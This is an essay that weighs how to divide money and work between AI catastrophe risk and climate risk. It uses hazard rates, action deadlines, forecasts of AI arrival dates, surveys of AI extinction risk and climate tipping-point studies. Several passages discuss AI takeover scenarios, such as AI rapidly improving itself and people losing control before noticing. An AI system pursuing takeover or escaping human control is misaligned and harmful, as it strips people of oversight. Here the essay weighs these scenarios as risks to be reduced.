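# Dividing effort between AI risk and climate risk when they arrive at different times

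## The decision and the quantities it needs

Climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are both global catastrophic risks, meaning that they could kill or impoverish people across the whole world. Efforts to reduce them now draw on some of the same donors, officials and scientists, and because money and skilled people are scarce, anyone who wants to reduce these risks has to choose between them. The two are hard to compare. Climate change is already doing harm through a mechanism that scientists understand well, but its worst effects may take decades or centuries to arrive. An AI catastrophe has not happened but could happen within years, and estimates of its probability are mostly expert judgement.

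Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for research on neural networks, compared the two risks in May 2023, shortly after resigning from Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told Reuters that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change, which he called "a huge risk too" (*AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*, 2023). One difference he saw was that people know how to deal with climate change, by no longer burning carbon, whereas for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do".

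Daniel (2023) covered the interview for the magazine Fortune in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*, a headline that stretfches Hinton's claim from "more urgent" to "a bigger threat". Daniel also quoted a tweet in which Hinton wanted AI development to continue, with "comparable resources" going into making it safe. He meant comparable to the resources spent on building AI, and did not propose taking money from climate work.

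### What "urgent" can mean

Someone who calls a risk urgent may mean that it is likely, that it is soon, that too few people are working on it, or that the time for useful work is running out. Any of these can be true without the others. An asteroid due to strike next week is likely and soon, but if no rocket is ready, there is no useful work left to do. An ice sheet may take centuries to melt, while the emissions that make the melting unavoidable happen in the next few decades. Hinton told Reuters that the AI risk was "close enough" to justify working very hard on it now, which is a claim about timing, and asked for "a lot of resources", which suggests neglect. The lack of a remedy for AI risk is a reason to start research early, but also a reason to expect less from each year of it.

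A 2015 model shows how much these meanings can differ. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models the value of a little extra work on a problem as the probability of facing the problem, multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. For problems of very uncertain difficulty, the second factor is proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work that people will have done before they need the solution. The paper compares human-level AI within 20 years to human-level AI 20 to 70 years away, using rough estimates from a few of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median answers made the early case 0.22 times as likely as the later one. But present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and the later case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so a unit of work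 aimed at the early case was worth about three times as much, even though that case was less likely.

That result is sensitive to the model's assumptions. Estimates for the last ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, and at 1.4 the answer falls to about 0.5, which favours the later case. A second version of the model, in which work today attracts more work tomorrow, also favours the later case. The structure of the comparison still holds. Likelihood and earliness favoured different cases, and the early date mattered because it left less time for other people to help and made present work more relevant.

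### Who is deciding

A government setting a national budget decides how much to spend in total. It can spend enough to change how much the next pound achieves, it has laws and taxes as well as money, and it has to justify the cost to voters. *Longtermists*, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, often ignore this last constraint when they argue for spending to prevent catastrophes. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, a chapter in the collection *Essays on Longtermism*, points out that one prominent version of the argument would have humanity reduce existential risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people now alive. The chapter advises longtermists to support ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics, which weighs what citizens gain against what they pay.

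A foundation adds a small amount to what others already spend, so it needs to know the marginal value of its money, meaning the good that the next unit does. A field's average achievement is a poor guide to this. A foundation that expects climate change to do more damage than AI could still give everything to AI safety, because governments and companies already fund the best climate projects. A foundation more worried about AI could likewise fund climate work if it found a cheap project that everyone else had missed.

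A researcher has one career and cannot put 30% of it into a second field without losing much of the benefit of specialising. Ability and interest matter more here than in the other two cases, and so does the risk of guessing wrong. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord describes someone who spends a decade on making AI safer and then learns that another part of the problem, or another risk, mattered more. Waiting also has disadvantages, because early training is useful for longer and some research has to proceed in stages, each of which needs the one before. Ord concludes in *Broad Timelines* that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world matters for one person's plans, and even more for the portfolio of work that people build together. A whole field can prepare for both early and late arrival, but one person usually has to choose, and the better choice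 depends on what everyone else has chosen.

### Hazard, survival and cumulative probability

Nobody knows when either catastrophe would come, so dates have to enter the calculation as probabilities. The **hazard rate** is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The **survival probability** is the chance that the event has not happened by a given date. To find it, multiply together the chances of getting safely through each year:

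S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

Here hₜ is the hazard rate in year t. The cumulative probability that the event has happened by year t is 1 − S(t).

If an event has a constant hazard of 1% a year, the chance of getting through ten years without it is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so its cumulative probability is about 10%. Over a hundred years, the cumulative probability is about 63%. It stays below 100% because each year's 1% applies only if the event has not already happened. The chance today that the event falls exactly in year 50 is therefore 0.61%, which is the 1% hazard times the 61% chance of getting that far without it. The list of these single-year probabilities is the event's **arrival-time profile**.

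Hazards need not be constant. The table compares that steady risk with two invented ones, one that peaks early and one that climbs slowly.

| Hazard rate | Cumulative probability by year 10 | By year 50 | By year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 1% every year | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| Early peak: 2% a year for ten years, then 0.2% a year | 18.3% | 24.6% | 31.8% |
| Slow climb: 0.0075% in year 1, rising evenly to 0.75% in year 100 | 0.4% | 9.1% | 31.6% |

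The early peak and the slow climb carry almost the same risk over the century, but the timing of that risk matters a great deal for planning, so the hundred-year figure is not enough on its own. A project that takes ten years to produce results comes too late for more than half of the early-peak risk and for almost none of the slow-climb risk. If the first decade passes safely, the chance of the early-peak event over the remaining ninety years drops to 16.5%, while for the slow climb it is still 31.3%.

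A hazard rate must also refer to a definite event, and some official figures do not. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British finance ministry's guidance of February 2026, includes 1.0% a year for "catastrophic risk" in the rate at which officials discount future costs and benefits. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, found that this 1% combines existential risk, individual mortality and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified quantities. It therefore cannot be read as the hazard of a national disaster, which would imply the 63% in the table's first row. The reviewers would keep the number but justify it as an adjustment for public projects whose benefits rise and fall with the wider economy.

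### The date of harm and the action deadline

Dividing effort between the two risks requires an estimate of each risk's **action deadline** as well as its date of harm. The action deadline is the date after which work on a risk can no longer change the outcome, and it may fall long before anyone is hurt. For AI, Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes* places it on the day when people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might come years before a company deploys superhuman AI, or before the world economy begins doubling every four years.

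For climate, the gap comes from physical inertia. *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) distinguishes two thresholds that people often confuse. The tipping level is the amount of climate forcing (an imposed change in the planet's energy balance) that will cause a particular consequence if it lasts long enough. The point of no return is a climate state beyond which that consequence is inevitable even if the forcing falls. Because oceans and ice sheets respond slowly, the world can exceed a tipping level for a time and still avoid the consequence if the forcing falls soon enough. The slow response also means that damage can appear long after it has become inevitable.

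*The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues) estimates one such deadline, the latest year the world could begin to act and still have a 67% chance of keeping warming below 2 degrees in 2100. Under one scenario for the growth of renewable energy, that year is 2035, 65 years before the target date. Better odds would require an earlier start. Cutting emissions after 2035 would still help to prevent 3 degrees of warming. Climate change has many deadlines, one for each outcome that people might still avoid. It is less clear whether AI has a single sharp deadline.

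Suppose, for illustration, that an AI catastrophe would strike in 2040 and an ice sheet would collapse in 2200, and that the action deadline for both is 2035. The harms are 160 years apart, but the time left to work on them is the same. Hazard rates therefore apply to deadlines as well as to harms. If a researcher needs six years of training and the deadline has a 10% chance of passing each year, the chance that the work can still help when the training ends is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If the deadline has a 1% chance of passing each year, the chance that the work can still help is 94%.

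### Existential and recoverable loss

An **existential catastrophe** is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) names two forms besides extinction: a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a civilisation that survives but stays locked into a terrible form. The entry *Existential catastrophe* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, adds that a collapse has to be global to count. A famine that killed a hundred million people would not be an existential catastrophe if the world later recovered.

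Philosophers disagree about exactly what counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define the loss in terms of potential or expected value, and whether to judge it before or after the outcome is known. If the loss is defined by expected value, an event that badly damaged humanity's prospects could count even if good luck later restored them.

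The reason for drawing a line comes from a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit, recounted in The New York Review of Books. Parfit imagined peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people see the larger moral difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild, whereas killing everyone would also eliminate humanity's future.

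People disagree deeply about how much that future is worth, so the two kinds of loss need to be counted separately before they are added. Suppose one risk has a 10% chance of killing 80 million people, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, the expected toll is 8 million deaths in each case. If we also count 80 billion people who would otherwise have been born, the second risk becomes eleven times as bad as the first. A single total would hide the decision to count future people, while separate totals let a reader who rejects that decision change one figure and keep the rest.

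AI risk and climate risk each belong in both accounts, because an AI disaster could be large but recoverable, and climate change could in principle contribute to an unrecoverable collapse. Each possible outcome should go into only one account, or the total will count it twice.

### The steps in order

For either account, the value of one more unit of money or work on a risk is a sum over future years:

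value = sum over t of (fall in the probability of harm in year t) × (weight given to year t) × (size of the loss in year t)

A unit of effort that arrives after the action deadline adds nothing, because it can't lower any probability. Getting from this formula to a division of effort takes eight steps, most of which use the results of earlier ones.

1. **Timing.** Estimate the arrival-time profile of each catastrophe, and do the same for the action deadlines.
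2. **Discounting.** Decide how much a harm in 2100 counts against the same harm in 2030. Greater wealth, the chance that nobody will be there to benefit, and plain impatience are different reasons for a discount, and accepting one does not commit anyone to the others.
3. **Size of loss.** Fill in the recoverable and existential accounts, including outcomes that are unlikely but so large that they could dominate the average.
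4. **Marginal value.** Estimate how far one more unit lowers the probability or the damage, given what other people will spend.
5. **When to spend.** Compare acting now with saving, training or waiting for better information, any of which is worthless if the deadline passes first.
6. **Interaction.** Adjust for the effect of each risk on the other. Powerful AI might speed up clean energy or add to the demand for electricity, and an existential AI catastrophe in 2040 would cancel the benefit that people in 2100 were going to get from climate work.
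7. **The split.** Move effort towards the risk with the higher marginal value until the two are equal. A national budget may reach that point. A small donor may run out of money first, in which case the whole gift goes to one risk.
8. **A check on the result.** Change the doubtful inputs and see whether the split holds. Then look for double counting of nearness, which may already have raised a risk's score through the discount rate and through the shorter time in which others can help. Any further imminence weight, meaning extra priority for a risk because it is near, would need a justification of its own.

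## Estimate when each risk arrives and when action stops helping

The AI catastrophe that worries researchers most would take two steps. Someone has to build AI powerful enough to cause it, and people then have to lose control of that AI or misuse it. Forecasters usually estimate the steps separately, and the arrival-time profile comes from multiplying them:

chance of catastrophe in year t = chance that transformative AI arrives in year t × chance of catastrophe if it arrives then

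*Transformative AI* means AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. The formula leaves out disasters that weaker AI could cause, such as an attack with a pathogen that a chatbot helped design. Most of those would be recoverable and belong in the other account. The formula also dates the catastrophe to the year the technology arrives, although the harm might come some years later.

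### When transformative AI might arrive

In March 2026 Ord gave a median date of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. His 80% range ran from 3 to 100 years away, with a 10% chance of arrival before that range and 10% after it. He gave about a 1 in 5 chance of it arriving within five years. His range is wide because well-informed people still disagree about the date, and he thinks none of them has good grounds for assuming the others are wrong.

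Many of those people are unsure themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting powerful AI early. Yet in a forecast of his that Ord reproduced, he gave only a 27% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive by 2028, the year he considered most likely. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

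Kokotajlo's dates have since moved earlier. His group, the AI Futures Project, tracks a milestone called the automated coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. His median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One method behind the group's later forecasts, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that factor at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to a factor of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads from August 2026 to the spring of 2028. The date becomes 2030 if the present factor is only 1.04,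 which he treats as roughly a lower bound, and the autumn of 2027 if it is 4, the average that Anthropic's staff gave in an internal survey.

These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible. A government that slowed it down would push the dates back, so a funder who expects regulation should use later dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute polled AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. The median expert saw an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100 and, if it comes by then, a median date of 2050. People often quote the 2050 date without the 80% chance. After accounting for the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive by 2100, the chance of AGI is about 20% by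 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in the late 2050s.

In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). He means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, gave 2040 as his median for full automation that month, when Patel interviewed him and Kokotajlo for a debate (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

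| Forecaster | Milestone | Chance at an early date | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | Agent with typical human cognitive abilities | 65% before 2028 | Before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 27% by 2028 | 2030 |
| Ord, March 2026 | Could take over the world; doubles the rate of progress | 20% by 2031 | 2038 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 10–20% for runaway AI progress within three years | 2040 |
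| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at limited cost | 20% by 2039 | Late 2050s |

Some of this disagreement comes from the definitions. The panel's AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that was superhuman at programming, hacking and persuasion but poor at running a law firm would fail that test but could still be dangerous. Legg's milestone has the opposite problem, because an agent with ordinary human abilities could meet it and might not transform anything. Ord's definition is the closest to the one needed for dividing effort between the risks, because it includes the power to take over.

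Recent experience favours the earlier dates. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. The panel's short-term forecasts had a similar problem. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

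Software is only one kind of work, and forecasters have changed direction before. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that nearly all the named forecasters it tracks moved their dates later during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. These swings are a good reason to keep Ord's wide range, perhaps with somewhat more weight on earlier dates.

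### The chance of catastrophe if it comes

For many years the standard figure for the risk of AI catastrophe came from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. It asked how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The question set no date and did not assume that transformative AI arrives. Someone who thinks transformative AI is 80% likely to arrive, and puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 5%, must put the chance of catastrophe if it does arrive at about 6%.

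Critics doubted that the answers meant much. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made that complaint in its headline and relayed the wider objection that speculation about the far future distracts people from AI's present harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, gives a fair answer to the narrower objection about wording. Each respondent answered two questions drawn from four versions, and the median was 5% on three versions and 10% on the fourth. The number is therefore a stable measure of what researchers say when asked, but it is weaker evidence about the risk itself, because expertise in building AI does not bring practice in forecasting social disasters.

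Estimates depend more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. Before hearing the speakers at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the researchers' survey, giving an average of 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since people already worried about AI are more likely to attend. Well-known individuals have published estimates from near zero to 99.9%, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many of them give no time frame and mean different things by "doom".

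*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament that tried to get past this by paying superforecasters and subject experts to exchange arguments over several months. The AI experts ended with a median of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and the superforecasters with 0.38%. Neither group moved far towards the other. AI has since progressed faster than the superforecasters predicted, which weakens their case for a late arrival. It is less clear that this weakens their low estimate of the danger, since a person can misjudge how fast a technology will develop and still be right that people will control it.

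Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) estimated a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the following century. For years that was the best-known estimate from someone who had compared many risks.

Paul Christiano's recent figures are far higher. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, was head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and "significantly more" than 10% if developers go at full speed. He also saw perhaps a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year unless they slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, noted that he was speaking as a private citizen and that one of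 his reasons was the hundreds of mathematical results AI systems had produced in about a month. A week earlier, in a lecture that Wells (2026) discusses at length in *Driverless*, Christiano called the risk over three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

If superintelligence has a 1 in 3 chance of arriving within the year, and a takeover has more than a 10% chance, then the second step, a takeover given that superintelligence arrives, has at least a 30% chance. Christiano's warning is more pessimistic about both steps than the researchers' survey. A 50% chance over three years is a hazard of 21% a year, roughly five times Ord's rate for the mere arrival of transformative AI over the next five years.

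Erdil's main objection is about speed. Christiano and Kokotajlo expect that AI able to do AI research will improve itself in a fast loop, making years of progress in months, even with a fixed supply of computer chips. Erdil told Patel that the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this in the next three years, whereas Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If progress were slower, people would see smaller failures first and could respond to them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, go further and argue that society takes decades to adopt powerful technologies, that power depends on resources and permission as well as intelligence, and that ordinary safeguards such as monitoring and access limits can work even on AI whose goals are imperfect. Today's AI systems also mostly treat people well, which supports the sceptics, though Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much that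 reveals about systems far more capable than their users.

The claim that AI research is hard to automate was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The argument from slow adoption does little to rule out a disaster that begins inside an AI company before anyone else adopts the technology. The argument about safeguards has held up better, because nobody has yet tested whether people can control AI that is far more capable than they are.

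### The AI profile

The published points on Ord's distribution are enough for a rough profile. The chance of catastrophe after arrival is the weaker input, but 10% is a reasonable starting point. Dividing Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 risk over a century by his 90% chance of arrival in that century gives a similar figure, 11%, although he made the two estimates six years apart. The table compares a constant 10% with a version in which people are less prepared for an early arrival.

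| Years from March 2026 | Chance that transformative AI arrives | Hazard rate of arrival | Chance of catastrophe at a constant 10% | Chance of catastrophe at 20%, then 10%, then 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 20% | 4.4% a year | 2% | 4% |
| 6–12 | 30% | 6.5% a year | 3% | 3% |
| 13–100 | 40% | 1.8% a year | 4% | 2% |
| Whole century | 90% | | 9% | 9% |

Both versions add up to 9% over the century, but the share of that risk falling in the first five years is 22% in the first version and 44% in the second. Survey answers about "this century" alone cannot distinguish them, and the difference could determine whether a ten-year research programme is worth funding.

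The chance of arrival in any given year, if it hasn't happened already, also drops after 2038. That makes sense because if AI companies have tried extremely hard for another decade without success, the problem is probably harder than it looked in 2026.

The chance of catastrophe after arrival is more uncertain than the arrival date. Ord's and Kokotajlo's probabilities of arrival by the early 2030s differ by a factor of about three, while serious estimates of the chance of catastrophe after arrival range from under 1% to over 30%. At 1%, the AI risk over the next five years is 0.2%, and at 30% it is 6%. The superforecasters' 0.38%, spread evenly to the end of the century, is about 0.005% a year, roughly one two-thousandth of Christiano's figure for 2027.

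### Warming and its damage

Climate change is certain to cause some harm because the planet is already about 1.4°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, so it is more useful to estimate the harm in each year rather than a single arrival date. The *Lancet Countdown* (2025), an annual review of health and climate, estimated that heat kills about 546,000 people a year, though warming causes only some of these deaths.

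The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carry out their pledges. Warming has roughly a two in three chance of staying below these levels, so current policies leave about a one in three chance of exceeding 2.8°C. The previous year's report projected 3.1°C under current policies. Some of the improvement came from changes in method, and the planned American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement will cancel about 0.1°C of it.

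Economists disagree far more about the damage from warming than climate scientists do about the temperature. *Dependence of economic impacts of climate change on anthropogenically directed pathways* (Takakura et al., 2019) adds up the effects on farming, health, labour, flooding and energy, and finds losses of up to 8.6% of world output in 2100 under very high emissions. *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2015) instead extrapolates from how economies responded to hot and cool years in the past, and projects average incomes 23% lower in 2100 than they would have been without warming.

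The best-known recent estimate of economic damage from climate change no longer stands. In *The economic commitment of climate change* (*Nature*, April 2024), Kotz, Levermann and Wenz used four decades of data from more than 1,600 regions and concluded that past emissions had committed the world to incomes 19% lower by mid-century than they would be without climate change, with a likely range of 11–29%. Central banks built the results into their stress tests. In *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*, Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025) then showed that removing Uzbekistan, whose data were faulty, cut the projected loss in 2100 from 62% to 23%. Other critics found that the method treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they are, which made the results look too certain.

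*Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025 because the corrections were too large for an erratum. The original team's revised analysis gives a loss of 17% by mid-century, with a wider range of 6–31%. A funder should not rely on that version until other researchers have checked it. The retraction removes a reason to think the damage before 2050 is both very large and already unavoidable, but it isn't evidence that the damage is small, and other estimates remain.

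If incomes grew by 2% a year for 26 years without climate damage, they would rise by 67%. A loss of 19% would have reduced that rise to 36%, so people would still have been richer than they are today. Estimates of this kind belong in the recoverable account. They are also global averages, and heat does the most harm in countries that are already poor.

### Tipping points

A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing on its own, often irreversibly on human timescales. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022) reviews the evidence for each system and estimates its threshold and how long the change would take.

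| System | Warming that triggers it, best estimate (range) | Time to unfold, best estimate (range) |
|---|---|---|
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) |
| Amazon rainforest dieback | 3.5°C (2.0–6.0) | 100 years (50–200) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0°C (1.4–8.0) | 50 years (15–300) |

The Atlantic overturning circulation is the system of currents that carries warm water north and keeps Europe mild. The timing of its possible collapse is the most disputed of the three. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had medium confidence that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) looked for signs of instability in a long record of sea temperatures and predicted a collapse around the middle of the century, with a 95%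 range of 2025 to 2095. *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (Ben-Yami and colleagues, 2024) repeated that kind of calculation with different but defensible choices of data and got dates from 2050 to 8065, so the mid-century date deserves little weight.

Climate models that simulate the ocean directly suggest a slower but still worrying collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation. *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse* (Drijfhout et al., 2025) reports projections that run past 2100. The circulation shut down in 70% of the runs with high emissions, 37% of those with intermediate emissions and 25% of those with low emissions. The shutdown followed a failure of surface water to sink in the far north, which typically began decades earlier, within this century. These percentages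 are shares of runs from imperfect models, not probabilities, but the results suggest that a collapse in the twenty-second century could become unavoidable in the twenty-first.

Both warming and deforestation threaten the Amazon. *Critical transitions in the Amazon forest system* (Flores et al., 2024) estimates that by 2050 between 10% and 47% of the forest will face combined stresses that could turn it into another ecosystem, such as degraded woodland or savannah. Much of this exposed forest may survive.

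It may already be too late for emissions cuts to prevent some of the ice-shelf melting in West Antarctica. In *Unavoidable future increase in West Antarctic ice-shelf melting*, Naughten, Holland and De Rydt (2023) simulated the ocean that melts the floating shelves from below. In their simulations, the water warmed about three times as fast this century as last, and at nearly the same rate whether the world met its most ambitious climate target or followed an intermediate emissions path. The shelves hold back an ice sheet that could raise sea level by several metres. Lower emissions might still slow the ice sheet's retreat after 2100.

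Möller and colleagues (2024) combined these three systems with the Greenland ice sheet in *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*. They estimated that if the world follows current policies for the rest of this century, there is a 45% chance that at least one of the four will tip by 2300, even if later generations bring the temperature back below 1.5°C. That averages only about 0.2% a year because the period is so long, but the policies of the next few decades determine a large part of the total.

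### Whether warming could end civilisation

None of these changes would directly kill everyone, so whether climate change counts as an existential risk depends on what they might lead to.

Kemp, Xu, Depledge and colleagues (2022) argued in *Climate Endgame* that scientists have neglected this question. They said research has concentrated on warming below 2°C, partly because of the Paris Agreement's targets and partly because scientists prefer to avoid seeming alarmist. They wanted studies of how famine, extreme weather, war and disease could combine. In one of their examples, the number of people living in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C could rise from about 30 million now to 2 billion by 2070 if emissions and population growth are fairly high. The affected areas would include two countries with nuclear weapons and seven laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens.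 The paper gives no probability of collapse, but the researchers argued that sensible risk management looks at the worst cases before anyone knows how likely they are.

In *Climate Change and Longtermism*, Halstead (2022) could not build a plausible model in which climate change's direct risk of extinction was above 1 in 100,000. The most extreme emissions scenarios now look unlikely because clean energy has become cheap. The Earth was more than 10°C warmer around 50 million years ago, without a mass extinction of mammals. People already farm across a wide range of temperatures, and most projections that allow for better farming methods show food production still growing this century. Halstead regards war between great powers as the main indirect danger, but thinks climate change is a fairly weak cause of it.

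The two sides mostly disagree about how to read economic models that find modest damage. These models leave out war, mass migration and the failure of states, so people on Kemp's side say the models can't rule out a collapse through those routes. The other side replies that something has to start the collapse, and if warming does only moderate damage to food, water and energy, it is hard to see what would push a functioning country into it. This reply seems right for the average country but weaker for the most fragile ones, where a moderate shock to the harvest could matter a great deal. A local collapse would still need a further event, such as a nuclear exchange, to become global.

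In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) questioned the claim that research neglects these risks, pointing out that much of the literature already relies on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Both complaints can be true, since a study can assume extreme warming and still ignore its political effects. Kemp and colleagues make a good case for more research, which holds even if the probability of catastrophe is low. Halstead's work is the better guide to the probability that climate change directly causes extinction, but the probability that it does so indirectly remains open.

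In *The Precipice*, Ord put existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000 over the century, a hundred times less than the risk he gave for AI. The ratio depends heavily on which sources one believes. AI is about four times as dangerous as climate change if we compare the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI with Ord's 0.1% for climate, and about 16,000 times as dangerous if we compare the AI researchers' mean of 16.2% with Halstead's 1 in 100,000 for climate. The definitions differ slightly, but AI is the larger risk in both comparisons. Climate change would rank higher only for someone who combined a sceptical view of AI with a much higher estimate of indirect climate risk than Ord's.

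### When action stops helping

The deadlines for acting on climate change come long before its worst harms because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. Warming depends on cumulative emissions, with about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. When emissions stop, the temperature roughly levels off and stays there for centuries. The world now emits about 42 billion tonnes a year, so each year of emissions adds about 0.02°C that later generations will have to live with or pay to reverse.

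The *Global Carbon Budget 2025* estimated that, from the start of 2026, the world could emit another 170 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. At current rates, that budget will be gone by the end of 2029. For a 67% chance of staying below 2°C, Aengenheyster and colleagues estimated that strong action must begin by 2035. At the recent pace of about 0.27°C a decade, the world will reach 2°C before 2050. That is above the best estimate of the tipping point for the West Antarctic ice sheet and at the lower end of the range for the Amazon. The ice would then take at least five centuries to disappear. A brief overshoot might not destroy it, so the true deadline is later than the date of crossing, but nobody knows by how much.

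Climate change has many deadlines, so the value of climate work declines gradually over several decades. Work done in 2060 will still reduce damage in 2150.

The arrival of transformative AI, as Ord defines it, is a rough deadline for action on AI risk, because from then on the AI could take over if its makers had given it the wrong goals. The harm might follow within months. Christiano described to Patel a process in which AI rapidly improves AI and people at some point lose the ability to control what they are producing. The gap between deadline and harm would then be much shorter than for climate change, although Kokotajlo's argument that people could lose control before anyone notices still applies.

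Some useful work on AI might not be finished before superintelligence arrives. Constantin reported Christiano's view that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft, and that fixing their security would take months, possibly 6 to 12. If superintelligence has a 1 in 3 chance of arriving within a year, spread evenly, a six-month project has an 18% chance of being late and a twelve-month project has a 33% chance. On Ord's distribution, the twelve-month project has only a 3–4% chance of being late.

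Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether AI research will soon speed itself up enough to make years of progress in months. If it does, there may be only one deadline for action, and it may pass before governments know it exists. If Erdil is right that it probably will not, AI risk would look more like climate risk, with a series of partial deadlines and time between them to learn from mistakes. The arguments that an AI catastrophe would come early and that it would come suddenly therefore both rest largely on the uncertain premise that this speedup will happen soon.

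The table compares the profiles. The AI profile uses Ord's dates and a constant 10% chance of catastrophe after arrival. The existential climate risk profile uses Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 and the assumption that the hazard rises steadily from zero, which puts half of the risk in the last thirty years of the century.

| | AI: existential | Climate: recoverable | Climate: existential |
|---|---|---|---|
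| **Near-term hazard** (five years) | 2%, or 0.4% a year; other estimates run from 0.005% to 10% a year | Harm is certain and already under way | About 1 in 400,000 |
| **Later hazard** | 3% more by 2038, then 4% over the rest of the century | About 2.8°C this century on current policies; 45% chance that a major system tips by 2300 | About 1 in 1,000 over the century; direct extinction below 1 in 100,000 |
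| **Action deadline** | Near the arrival of transformative AI: 20% chance that it passes by 2031, 50% by 2038 | A series: about 2029 for 1.5°C, 2035 for 2°C, later for higher levels | Unknown; emissions in this century do most to set it |
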